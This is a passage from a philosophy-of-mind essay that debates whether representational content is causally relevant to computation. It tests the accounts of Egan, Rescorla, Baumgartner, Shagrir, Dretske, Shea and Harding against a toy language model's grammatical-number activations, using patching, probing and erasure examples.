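In the toy model, patching the number position changed the preferred verb and patching the living/lifeless position did not. Egan would take these results as evidence about a vehicle (the position along the number direction) and the function that the later layers compute from it. To complete the theory proper, the researcher also needs the ecological fact that plural subjects usually produce positive positions in English text. Researchers can establish this by probing many activations, but not from a single patch. With these claims established,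 saying that the position "represents plural" adds no prediction about what the model will do. It reminds the reader that the computation matters because it gets English agreement right.

On this reading, a patching experiment could not discover the one thing the state is really about. A linguist interested in agreement might say the state represents the subject as plural, and an engineer interested in prediction might say it represents a plural verb as likely to come next. Both could be good glosses on the same theory.

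However, Egan limits what content theorists can attribute to a state. The state must have a causal connection or some other fit with the world, and the system must use it in a way that serves the capacity in question. The toy model's living/lifeless direction fails the use requirement, so it has no place in a gloss on agreement. Patching therefore bears on content indirectly, by showing which attributions meet that requirement. Egan's standard is stricter than some practice in machine learning. Williams and colleagues note that people in the field sometimes call any intermediate activation pattern a representation, whether or not it has a clear role in encoding content.

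### Why this is not a denial of content

Noam Chomsky holds the more radical view that there is no meaningful question about the content of the internal states in a theory like Marr's. Egan compares this to removing the interpretation function from the adder and keeping only the vehicles. She agrees with Chomsky that words like "mistake" have no place in the theory proper, but she thinks he underestimates the importance of the informal presentation. Without it, we couldn't see that a theory of some mechanism was a theory of vision. She also objects that if a representation is just any intermediate state of an intelligent system, far too many things will count as representations.

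Schweizer also calls content a gloss, but he concludes that nobody could be wrong about what a state is about. For Egan, facts about causes and use constrain the gloss, and once theorists have settled on one, the system can misrepresent by that gloss's standards. She also rejects the idea that representations are useful fictions, because a vehicle can cause things, which a fictional object cannot do.

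Egan's claim that the theory proper includes mathematical content is harder to assess. In 2014, she wrote that computational states have their mathematical contents essentially, though even these contents had a practical rationale. In the précis, she says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, explains the book's view by comparing it to measurement. When an object has a mass of seven grams, the number seven just marks the object's place on a scale, and the object has no interesting relation to the number itself. Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should be called "content" at all. If it shouldn't, Egan's theory proper contains no more content than Chomsky's, and their views differ in the gloss.

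The comparison with measurement also explains why the screening-off argument does not much trouble Egan. Nobody worries about how the number 20 could warm a room, because we use the number to describe the temperature that does the warming. Dretske wanted a theory to explain how content influences behavior. Egan replies that this "puts the cart before the horse", because theorists choose a content to pick out an important part of a state's causes and effects. Calling the frog's state "fly" draws attention to what normally triggers it, and calling it "frog food" draws attention to what happens after the frog has eaten. Content looks causally relevant because people select it for its connection with the causes. Egan therefore already accepts what the argument from syntax shows about the mechanism, and she doesn't think it makes content any less useful.

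### Can vehicles be real if content is not?

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan cannot separate vehicles from content in this way. A brain contains a huge number of signals, and nothing marks which of them are vehicles. Neuroscientists start with something like a visual cue or a movement, look for activity that correlates with it, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. They then revise their ideas about content, function and vehicle together. They may decide that the timing of a cell's pulses matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. Because content guides the search for vehicles at every stage, Mace and Roskies think that placing content outside the theory is just a verbal manoeuvre. They predict that Egan's position will collapse either into realism about content or into a view on which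 vehicles also depend on our purposes. Ramsey similarly argues in *Defending Representation Realism* (2021) that deflationary views either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or the elimination of content.

Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a cue or a movement is one of the objective facts that help to determine content, not content itself, and that its causal relation to the vehicle belongs to the theory proper. Attributing content provisionally may help a scientist find a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the vehicle has that content essentially. Scientists also want theories that hold in other environments, where the gloss that guided the discovery may not apply. Shagrir gives the example of a device that can be read as two different logic gates, and Egan responds similarly in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts settle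 what it computes.

The reply works well for the simplest experiments on grammatical number. A researcher has to sort prompts into singular and plural before looking for a number direction, but that sorting is based on the English sentences and does not assume that anything inside the model is about number. It is less clear that the causal facts alone tell us which activations count as the same vehicle. The activations (0, 2) and (2, 0) have the same effect on the toy model's choice between "is" and "are". If the model also had to choose "which" after "The keys" and "who" after "The children", the two activations would have different effects. Egan could say that both directions are real and that our interests only determine which one we study. That is a good answer when the directions separate as neatly as in the toy model. In the real models Schiffman studied, the activation still favoured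 the wrong verb after he removed the number axis, so it is harder to say what the vehicle includes.

A reader commenting on the précis raised a related doubt. Calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, so interpretation seems to enter before the theory begins. Egan granted that scientists use content to describe the capacity they want to explain, but denied that their explanation must therefore use content too.

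### Decoding faces

Egan's case for the gloss depends heavily on indeterminacy, the claim that no natural relation picks out one content from the candidates. Orlandi objects that even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide the matter. Orlandi also thinks that the argument from identical mechanisms begs the question. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on where it is and what it measures. Perhaps a filter in the visual system and one in the auditory system are likewise different kinds of state, even if they perform the same computation.

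Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues against Egan using her own criteria. He accepts that content belongs in the theory proper only if scientists use it to tell states apart and a natural relation fixes it, regardless of what readers find convenient. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets both conditions.

Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers. Half captured shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half captured appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that each face cell responds roughly as if it were computing a dot product, multiplying each of the face's numbers by the cell's weight for that number and adding the results. Suppose a face has two shape numbers and one appearance number, (2, −1, 3). A cell with the weights (1, 0.5, 0) responds only to shape and gives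 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. A cell with the weights (0, 0, 1) responds only to appearance and gives 3. Heemskerk says that both cells compute the same function, the dot product, and that Chang and Tsao must therefore be distinguishing them by content.

To show that this content matters to the brain, Heemskerk turns to *decoding*, the recovery of information from neural activity. A scientist with good instruments can often recover more than the rest of the brain can. Heemskerk cites Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only some of the information they could decode was statistically related to behaviour. He therefore limits a state's content to what upstream parts of the system can detect and downstream parts can decode. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50, then a scientist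 can decode the difference between green and blue from the neuron but the rest of the brain can't. Heemskerk allows that "face" may be just a gloss on the cells that Chang and Tsao studied. He claims only that the cells have "shape" and "appearance" contents, in the technical sense that the experiment defined.

The restriction to what the system can decode is valuable and favours interventions over probes. Chang and Tsao very accurately reconstructed the faces their monkeys had seen, but Heemskerk concedes that it is still a hypothesis that the brain uses the same code, and that this needs further tests.

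Heemskerk's argument against Egan is less secure. The two cells compute different functions, since one takes a dot product with (1, 0.5, 0) and the other with (0, 0, 1). Heemskerk replies that no mathematical principle determines these weights, which make sense only in relation to features of real faces. But Egan's ecological component already covers the relation between a cell's activity and those features. Heemskerk thinks this component is too broad to be content, since faces are also found together with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. However, Egan's requirement of use would also exclude hands.

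Heemskerk's thought experiment has a similar difficulty. He imagines that all faces become flat and each emits a distinctive sound, which the cells then encode instead of shape. The animal either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them by a different strategy, so he concludes that a change of content changes the system. But he says that in the second case the mathematical function must change, because the cell's response profile has changed. If a new response profile makes a new function, the original shape and appearance cells also computed different functions, and Egan can tell them apart without mentioning content. Her own Twin Earth case changes the content while keeping the mechanism fixed, and the system works as before.

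Requiring precise terms can still narrow the theorist's choice. A theorist might describe the number direction as representing "the subject is grammatically plural" or "a plural verb is likely". These descriptions can differ, because British writers often put "are" after singular nouns such as "team". If a model trained on their texts gave "The team" a positive position on that direction, the second description would fit its activations better than the first, regardless of which one the theorist preferred.

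## The view that content makes a causal difference

Egan thinks content looks causally relevant only because theorists choose it for its connection with the real causes. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla (2012) uses James Woodward's interventionist test of causal relevance to argue that content can itself be one of the causes. He explains the main steps informally in *Bayesian Models*, an interview for the philosophy website 3:16.

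Earlier defenders of content, including Fodor, mostly accepted that computation responds to syntax and not to meaning, then tried to find a causal role for meaning anyway. Rescorla rejects their starting premise because he thinks it leaves almost no room for meaning to have a causal role.

### Changing what someone wants

On Woodward's theory, to explain something is to give information about what would have happened if someone had changed its causes. Heating the gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so temperature helps to explain pressure. We can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp won't make the pole taller, so the shadow doesn't explain the height. We can reach both conclusions without knowing a mechanism. The gas law relates pressure to temperature, volume and quantity of gas without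 describing molecules. This matters for the debate about content, because a theory that accepted only mechanisms as explanations would favour syntax over content from the start.

Rescorla applies the test to the person who walks to the sink because she wants water. If someone changed the object of her desire from water to orange juice, she would have a different mental representation and behave differently. Changing the content would therefore change her behaviour, as the test requires.

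His scientific example comes from the study of motion perception. Psychologists explain several illusions by supposing that the visual system assigns a high probability, in advance, to objects moving slowly. It then combines this expectation with a noisy measurement from the eyes. In a simplified version, the expectation is a bell curve centred on zero and the estimated speed is

measured speed × V / (V + N),

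where *V* is the variance of the expectation and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the measured speed is 10 and both variances are 4, the estimate is 5, so the object looks slower than it is. If experimenters weaken the expectation until *V* is 12, the estimate rises to 7.5. Rescorla reports that manipulating the expectation does make things appear to move faster. The model describes what the experimenters change in terms of its content, as a probability *that objects move slowly*, and it includes no details about neurons.

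Memory experiments are an even simpler case. In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen describes a study design in which experimenters show people a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and later tell them, falsely, that the hat was red. Many then say they saw a red hat. He argues that if the study uses random assignment and a suitable comparison group, the experimenters have intervened on a belief and changed what people say.

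### Which systems the argument covers

Rescorla holds that content makes a causal difference in some computing systems but not all. He distinguishes *derived intentionality*, where outside observers assign meanings to a system's states, from *original intentionality*, where the system helps to produce those meanings, perhaps with help from evolution and its causal history. Digital computers are his standard example of the derived kind. A programmer can decide that a symbol stands for a number or for a place on a map, and the machine will run the same way, so the meaning fails the interventionist test. A person's thought of water is different because its content depends partly on its role in the rest of her thinking and on her dealings with water. Rescorla holds that in systems with original intentionality, at least some changes of content would affect later processing.

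He leaves open what to say about a very sophisticated robot, and the same uncertainty applies to language models. If the toy model's activation (0, 2) means "plural" only because we read it that way, its content has no effects. But if the content comes from the model's training and from how its later layers use the state, then with the training and weights held fixed, we could make the state mean "singular" only by replacing it with a different activation, such as (−2, 0). That would lower the probability of "are" from 0.88 to 0.12.

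The toy model's twin is consistent with this view. Moving from one network to the other changes the content but not the verb, and Woodward's test requires only that *some* change to the property would change the effect. Similarly, weight is relevant to whether bridges collapse, even though adding a suitcase to a lorry usually won't make one collapse. It is harder to establish whether changing the activation counts as an intervention on the content.

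### Computation without meaningless symbols

Rescorla also disputes the idea that computation works on meaningless marks. Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer has a set of symbols and a table of rules for writing, erasing and moving between them. Rescorla points out that this definition puts few constraints on what a symbol is and does not require us to identify symbols by shape alone. He proposes that many mental representations are *semantically permeated*, meaning that what a representation stands for is part of what makes it that representation. On this view, a semantically permeated representation of water could not have stood for orange juice instead. In the argument from syntax, a symbol keeps its identity while its meaning varies, and Rescorla denies that this is possible for semantically permeated representations.

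The proposal has some support in scientific practice, so it is more than a redefinition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge argues that perceptual psychology identifies states by their relations to shapes, sizes and colours in the world and has little need for formal syntax. He therefore thinks we should ask what syntax would add to a theory that already uses content, instead of the usual question of what content adds to a syntactic theory. Defenders of syntax usually answer that we also want a local description of the mechanism that leaves out the system's history and surroundings.

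That answer is stronger for neural networks than for brains. Engineers wrote down the arithmetic of a neural network, and the same arithmetic runs on different chips, whereas nobody has written down a formal syntax for human vision, which may not have one. Permeated representations may be a good way to describe what a network does, but the arithmetic is already a complete description of the kind that Burge finds missing in psychology. So Rescorla's case for networks has to depend mainly on the interventionist test.

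### How much detail a cause should have

In 1992, Stephen Yablo gave a separate reason for counting mental properties as causes. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks at it. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Being red is a better candidate for the cause because it omits the shade, which made no difference. Being coloured would be a worse candidate than being red, since the pigeon ignores green things. Yablo used the term *proportionality* for the requirement that a cause include everything that mattered to the effect and omit what didn't.

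A similar idea appears in work on computation and on causation in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a computational explanation as one that identifies what makes a difference to the behaviour. In *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* (2009), Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that if causes are difference-makers, it is contingent whether a lower-level property excludes a higher-level one as a cause. In some cases, their argument supports the causal autonomy of the higher-level property.

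In the toy model, the exact numbers in an activation are like scarlet, and the property of representing the subject as plural is like red, because any activation with that property leads the model to prefer "are".

However, "has a positive sum" is also like red, and it is a syntactic property. Within one network, it picks out the same activations as the content does, so we can't use proportionality to choose between them without comparing networks. Suppose a second network trained on English happens to develop the opposite signs, so that plural subjects produce negative sums and later layers turn a negative sum into "are". The table compares it with the original and the twin.

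| Network | Sum after "The keys" | What "keys" means in its texts | Preferred verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on English | positive | several keys | are |
| Opposite signs, trained on English | negative | several keys | are |
| Twin, trained on the other community's texts | positive | one key | are |

If we compare the two English networks, the content stays the same while the sign of the sum changes, so the content is the more proportional explanation of "are". If we compare the original with its twin, the sign is the more proportional explanation. Researchers who study several models of English are making the first comparison, so they can naturally say that all of the models prefer "are" because they represent the subject as plural. This is a good reason to use content in a general theory of such models, but a weaker reason to think that the content of a state in one of them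 does something beyond what the sign does.

Laura Franklin-Hall has raised a doubt about proportionality itself. Suppose we compare only scarlet with cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so within that comparison scarlet makes a perfect difference, and nothing favours the more general "red". An interventionist can reply that the comparison should cover every colour the triangle might have had. In the toy model, swapping (−2, 0) for (0, 2) can't show on its own that number is what matters, because the exact activation values changed too. One also has to try (2, 0) and the other activations with the same content. Rescorla stays neutral about whether proportional explanations are better, and his argument doesn't depend on the answer.

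### Fat-handed interventions

Michael Baumgartner uses Woodward's theory to argue against the people who defend mental causes with it. His argument depends on the theory's strict conditions for interventions. As Eronen explains, an intervention on *X* that tests for an effect on *Y* must be wholly responsible for the change in *X*. It must not change *Y* directly or vary together with any cause of *Y* that lies off the path from *X* to *Y*. If patients who are given a drug also get other treatment that helps them recover, their recovery doesn't show that the drug works. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it changes another cause along with its target.

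Baumgartner argues in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that every intervention on a higher-level property has this fault. The argument applies to the toy model as follows, assuming for now that the activation fixes the content.

1. The content cannot change unless the activation changes.
2. The activation is a cause of the verb.
3. The activation is not on a path from the content to the verb, because the content does not cause the activation.
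4. So anything that changes the content also changes another cause of the verb, and does not count as an intervention on the content.
5. If there can be no intervention on the content, the content is not a cause of the verb.

Holding the activation fixed does not help, because that would fix the content too. Baumgartner points out that his argument relies on weaker premises than the classical exclusion arguments. As stated here, for example, it doesn't use the notion of a complete explanation, which Beakley found undefined in the earlier literature.

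The same reasoning would rule out many ordinary causes. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas while every molecule keeps the same speed, so by this reasoning temperature would not affect pressure. Syntax would also be ruled out, as it was under the exclusion premise, because it depends on the electrical state of the chip. Most scientists would sooner give up this reading of the theory than stop treating temperature as a cause.

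### The amended test

Woodward responded by relaxing the definition. An intervention on a higher-level property may also change the lower-level properties that determine it, since these are not separate causes that could be held constant. The intervention must still leave every other cause alone. Under the relaxed definition, moving the toy model's state from (−2, 0) to (0, 2) can count as an intervention on whether the model represents the subject as plural.

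The exemption has to be narrow. Patching the whole activation of "The children" into "The key" changes both animacy and number, so the change of verb does not make animacy a cause of "are". Number is a separate cause that the experimenter should have held fixed.

Relaxing the test also makes some interventions ambiguous. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, some worse for the heart than others, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Similarly, setting the toy model's content to "plural" gives "are" a probability of 0.88 if the new activation is (0, 2) and 0.73 if it is (0, 1). But any plural activation makes the model prefer "are" to "is", so content is a well-defined cause of that preference, though not of the exact probabilities.

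Baumgartner argues in the same paper that the amendment fails, because the weakened theory either does not apply to a higher-level property with physical effects or makes it meaningless to say that the property has such effects. His *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* reconstructs several later versions of interventionism that do leave room for mental causes. The remaining difficulty concerns evidence. Suppose one theorist thinks that both the content and the activation affect the verb, and another thinks that only the activation does. Any experiment that changes the content also changes the activation, so both theorists expect the same results from every experiment.

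An interventionist can say that no disagreement remains, because being a cause is just passing the test. This seems right for temperature. It also makes the claim about content easier to accept, because the claim is now only that replacing a state with one that has a different content would change the output. Schweizer could agree with that and still hold that the content is a projection.

Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, offers a different solution by limiting which properties may appear together in one causal model. A causal model, in Woodward's sense, is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Weslake requires that the variables in a model can be set independently, in every combination. If a state's activation fixes its content, no model may include both, but one model can relate content to the verb and another can relate activations to it. Under the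 version of interventionism that Weslake uses, a property is a cause if it is a cause in at least one such model, so content and activations don't compete as causes.

The philosopher Alexander Gebharter has challenged this view using causal Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows mark direct causes and each variable has a probability given its direct causes. If one network includes both activation and content, the content makes no difference to the probability of the verb once the activation is given, so there is no reason to draw an arrow from the content to the verb. Reuben Stern and Benjamin Eva respond to the challenge in *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023), since interventionism relies on these networks for its foundations. Weslake's rule would block Gebharter's argument by keeping the two variables out of the same network, but the view then depends heavily on that rule.

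### Wide content again

So far the discussion has assumed that the activation fixes the content. Weslake finds a corresponding assumption throughout the literature on exclusion, that the physical causes of behaviour are enough to determine the mental state. The toy model and its twin show that this is false for wide content.

This reverses Baumgartner's difficulty, because the content can now vary while the activation stays the same, so a single causal model may include both. But switching from one community's texts to the other's changes the content and not the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the worry about content with a car's shadow, which moves in a regular pattern although its position at one moment has no influence on its position later. We can test the shadow by moving a lamp without changing the car's motion. Switching communities is a similar test of wide content, and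 it shows no more causal influence for the content than for the shadow.

Weslake argues that interventionism can still reject the exclusion principle in cases like these, but he thinks the way it does so reveals a limitation of interventionism. Rescorla says that his 2012 paper also answers the Twin Earth objection. The interventionist case is stronger for contents that the two networks share, such as the noun being in the class that takes "are", because changing those contents requires a different activation.

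### Figdor on syntax outside the head

Figdor's reply to the argument from syntax would help here if it worked, because she denies that syntax has an advantage over wide content. She distinguishes two things that philosophers call syntax. One is a representation's logical or grammatical role, such as being a noun, and the other is its physical "shape", which in a brain might be a pattern of neural activity. On the usual account, the shape drives the processing, and the role has effects because it depends on the shape.

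Figdor argues that meaning could have effects in the same way. An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing could have whatever its surroundings were like, and a property of something inside the head need not be intrinsic. A heart is inside the body, for example, but an organ counts as a heart partly because its function is to pump blood in its normal environment. If neural "shapes" are like hearts in this respect, wide content may depend on them just as grammatical role does, and we could not consistently say that the role has effects but the meaning does not.

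Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, accepts the related conclusion that what counts as the vehicle of a content depends partly on things outside the system. Rescorla (2024), in *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, lists Horowitz and Bontly as holding similar views.

The exact numbers in the toy model's activation do not depend on the layer's surroundings, but researchers rarely treat exact numbers as the vehicle. They group (0, 2) with (2, 0) because the later layers produce the same verb, "is" or "are", from either one, so the grouping depends on something outside the layer. The later layers are still inside the network, though, and Figdor needs a case in which the correct grouping depends on the world outside the whole device.

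### One gate, two computations

The simple electronic gate that Shagrir describes in *Content, Computation and Externalism* may be such a case. It takes two input voltages between 0 and 10. If both are above 5, it outputs more than 5 volts. If both are below 2.5, it outputs less than 2.5. Otherwise, it outputs something between 2.5 and 5. The table uses 1, 4 and 8 volts to stand for the three ranges. The last two columns replace each voltage with a 1 if it is above the dividing line and a 0 if it is below.

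| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | Dividing line at 5 volts | Dividing line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1 and 8 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the line at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". With the line at 2.5, the output is 1 when either input is 1, so it computes "or". Schweizer's machine changed from "or" to "and" when we reinterpreted its symbols, whereas here the symbols themselves depend on how we group the voltages. Shagrir's full device has a second gate alongside this one. With the line at 5 volts, the two gates together add two binary digits, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is two in binary. With the line at 2.5, both gates compute "or", and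 the device no longer adds.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, except in special cases, a system's physical dynamics do not determine which function it computes. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*.

One might object that the gate computes a single function with three values, and that "and" and "or" are simplified versions of it. Shagrir replies that we don't classify devices this way. If two people each use a device to add, we count the devices as doing the same computation, even if only one device has a third voltage level that nobody uses. On his view, we classify a device by the structure that serves the task. Something must therefore select that structure from all those the device has, and he argues that it is an aspect of the content of the device's states.

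In *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content*, Harbecke and Shagrir defend content as a cause by appealing to cases where one physical state realises several computations. They argue that content can settle which computation the system performs, so they don't need to claim, as Rescorla does for systems like us, that computation is sensitive to content. They take no position on exactly how higher-level causes relate to physical ones.

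### Egan and Shagrir on the robot arm

In his comment on Egan's book, Shagrir describes a gate connected to a robot arm with touch sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. The gate emits a high voltage if at least one of its inputs is high. In one robot, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves when the gate's output is high. The arm therefore moves if there is pressure on either side, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes "or". In another robot, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves when the output is low. The output is low only if both inputs are low, so the arm moves only if there is pressure on both sides, and we explain this by saying that the gate computes "and".

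The gate is physically the same in both robots, so Shagrir concludes that the difference lies outside it, in what the voltages represent. A high input represents pressure in the first robot, while a low input does in the second. If the mathematical function belongs to Egan's theory proper, and content selects the function, then content can't belong only to the gloss.

Egan answers in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the facts outside the gate are causal, not representational. They concern how the sensors affect the voltages and, through them, the arm. The gate's internal organisation determines how it responds to each combination of voltages. She thinks these external and internal facts fully determine the computation, without any appeal to content. The causal facts may support a gloss on which a high voltage represents pressure, but the gloss does not explain why the arm moves.

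Egan is right that an engineer could predict every movement from the wiring diagram without using the word "represents". The example also has the fault Baumgartner identified. Turning the first robot into the second changes what the voltages represent, but only by changing how the sensors and the arm respond, and that change alone is enough to alter the arm's behaviour.

Shagrir's position is closer to Egan's than it appears. In the earlier paper, he says that his main argument does not depend on any particular theory of content, but in his examples he takes mental content to consist in causal covariance, meaning that states vary regularly with what they represent. If a voltage represents pressure only in this sense, the causal facts that Egan cites are the same facts that Shagrir calls semantic, and the two would disagree mainly about whether those facts should be called "content". Shagrir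 gives a causal role only to a kind of content that Egan already includes in her theory under another name.

That kind of content doesn't explain errors, as a faulty sensor shows. Suppose a short circuit in the first robot produces a high voltage when nothing touches the arm. The arm moves anyway, and we want to say that the voltage wrongly represented pressure. But the voltage no longer varies with pressure, so its present causal relations don't explain why the signal is an error. We also have to consider what the sensor is for. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (2025), by Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, uses functions to settle which computation a device performs, and Shagrir notes that they also appeal to facts about the environment. Functions of this kind could also explain misrepresentation, but they depend on what a device's designers intended or on the process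 that shaped it. A different history would not change what the arm does now if the wiring were the same.

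## The view that content is information a system uses

The history of a device like the robot arm can still explain why it is wired the way it is. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Researchers who say that a network represents something usually rely, knowingly or not, on a theory derived from his. On these theories, a state's content is information that the state carries and the system uses.

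### How a state gets its effects

When a room cools, a strip of two metals in the thermostat bends, closes a switch and starts the furnace. The drop in temperature explains why the furnace started just then, and Dretske called it the *triggering cause*. A different cause explains why bending the strip starts a furnace rather than, say, ringing a bell. An electrician connected the strip to the furnace because its shape indicates the temperature, and Dretske called this the *structuring cause*.

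The electrician who wires a thermostat has to know what its strip indicates. Dretske thought that no such person is needed when an animal learns. If an animal has an internal state that indicates food, and moving forward is rewarded only when there is food, learning will strengthen the connection between the state and the movement. The state comes to cause the movement because of what it indicates, and so it acquires the function of indicating food. Dretske identified the state's content with what it has the function of indicating.

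The function allows for error. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Dretske held that carrying information is *factive*, so a state cannot carry the information that the subject is plural when the subject is singular. In an earlier book (1981), he had made content depend only on where a state's information came from, as Bernache Maldonado (2025) explains in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*. With the function added, a state can represent something it currently fails to indicate, as a stuck fuel gauge still reads "full" when the tank is empty.

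The training of the toy model has the structure that Dretske describes. Let the later layers start with a margin of *w* × (*x* + *y*) + *v* × (*x* − *y*), where both weights are 0, so that "are" always has a probability of 0.5. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight after a sentence by

step size × (*t* − *p*) × (the number that the weight multiplies),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to "are", and *t* is 1 if the next word in the text was "are" and 0 if it was "is". With a step size of 0.5, "The keys are" changes *w* by 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and "The key is" changes it by 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−2) = 0.5. If we add up both changes before applying them, *w* becomes 1, which is the finished model's rule. The same sentences change *v* by −0.5 and +0.5, so it stays at 0. The later layers came to use the sum and ignore the difference because the sum varied with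 the next verb and the difference did not.

The calculation also shows limits to the theory. If English writers put "are" after singular and plural nouns equally often, the sum would still indicate the noun's number, but *w* would stay at 0. Information about the noun affects training only to the extent that it helps predict the next word. The structuring cause also explains only why the model has its connections, not what happens on a particular run, when the weights are already in place.

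### Shea on success and failure

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, instead uses content to explain why a system succeeds at a task on some occasions and fails on others. In his theory, a system has a *task function* if it produces an outcome robustly across different inputs and conditions, and if natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has preserved its tendency to do so. One of his examples is a squirrel that gets to a bird feeder by whatever route is open.

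An internal state helps with a task by standing in an *exploitable relation* to the world. One such relation is correlation. As Bernache Maldonado reports the definition, a state *F* carries *correlational information* about a condition *G* if

P(*G* | *F*) ≠ P(*G*).

If half of all subjects are plural but 90% of positive sums follow plural subjects, then a positive sum carries information about plurality. The other exploitable relation is *structural correspondence*, where relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a street map mirror distances between streets. Both relations are too common to determine content on their own. For example, a positive sum also correlates with the noun ending in *s*. But the model also gets the verb right after "The children", so the correlation with plurality explains its success better.

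Egan objected in 2020 that the correlations linking the state to the world and to the outcome already explain the success, and that calling the state a representation is again only a gloss. Shea replied that we need representation to understand "why some robustly produced outcomes rather than others should count as successes". He also says in the book that a purely neural account would leave out the connection between a brain state and the distant things the animal is responding to.

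His answer is convincing against someone who would describe only the activations and weights. Suppose "The maps" and "The key to the cabinets" both produce the activation (0, 1). The activation and weights explain why "are" has a probability of 0.73 after each phrase. But because they are the same in both cases, they can't explain why preferring "are" is right after the first phrase and wrong after the second. So although the activation screens off content from the verb, it doesn't screen off the subject's actual grammatical number from the model's success.

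However, Egan's description includes the correlation between the sum and the subject's grammatical number as well as the numbers themselves, so she can say that the model failed because the usual correlation broke down. She also doesn't need content to tell successes from failures, since English speakers had settled which verbs were correct before anyone looked inside a model. Shea's best remaining point is that robust outcomes, a history that preserved them, and internal states with exploitable relations to the environment occur together for a reason. He calls this a natural cluster, and a list of separate correlations would miss it. This is a good reason to think that "representation" refers to a real kind of thing, but it gives no reason to think that content does anything inside the system beyond what the members of the cluster do.

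### Harding's three tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this family of theories into experiments on language models. She asks when a *pattern of activations* represents a property such as grammatical number. A pattern is the set of activations that part of a model produces over all the inputs in a task. She offers three criteria as building blocks for different theories of representation, without claiming they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

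| Criterion | What has to be true | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The pattern carries information about the property | Train a probe to read the property off the activations |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform the task | Erase the information and see whether performance gets worse |
| Misrepresentation | An activation could be wrong about the property | After an error, edit the activation towards the truth and see whether the output improves |

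The test for information uses *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. If half of the subjects are plural, the uncertainty about number is 1 bit before the activation is known. A probe's average error, measured in bits, cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. So if a probe's average error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

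The test for use is harder because we know what arithmetic the later layers perform on the activation, but not how that arithmetic treats grammatical number. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and considers every successful probe that is a plausible substitute. If the later layers are linear, for example, the probes should be linear too. An erasure must make all of these probes' predictions about number less certain. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged, a requirement she calls the *control condition*.

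She explains why this condition is needed with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose a researcher erases grammatical number from a model's activation, and the model no longer prefers "waves" to "wave". The erasure may also have disrupted the model's analysis of which word is the subject, and that could have caused the change.

Two of the earlier interventions on "The key" left the toy model favoring neither "is" nor "are", but only one of them meets the control condition. Ablating the number direction gives (−1, 1), which keeps *x* − *y* at −2, so a living/lifeless probe makes the same prediction as before. Patching in the first unit from "The keys" gives (0, 0), which leaves that probe favoring neither answer, so only the ablation is good evidence that the model was using number.

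Existing erasure methods meet these conditions imperfectly. *Iterative null space projection* trains a linear probe to detect a property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the property. Harding notes that a nonlinear probe sometimes still can. The method may also damage other information that the model stores along overlapping directions. In practice, researchers can control for only a limited list of other properties. If they cannot change one property without changing another, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of the two the pattern represents.

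Showing that a system uses a state also does not fully settle what the state's content is. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the familiar example of the frog, in which researchers found the neural activity that supports catching prey but could not determine its content or format. Erasing one property while controlling for others narrows the options, but only among the properties the experimenter thought to test.

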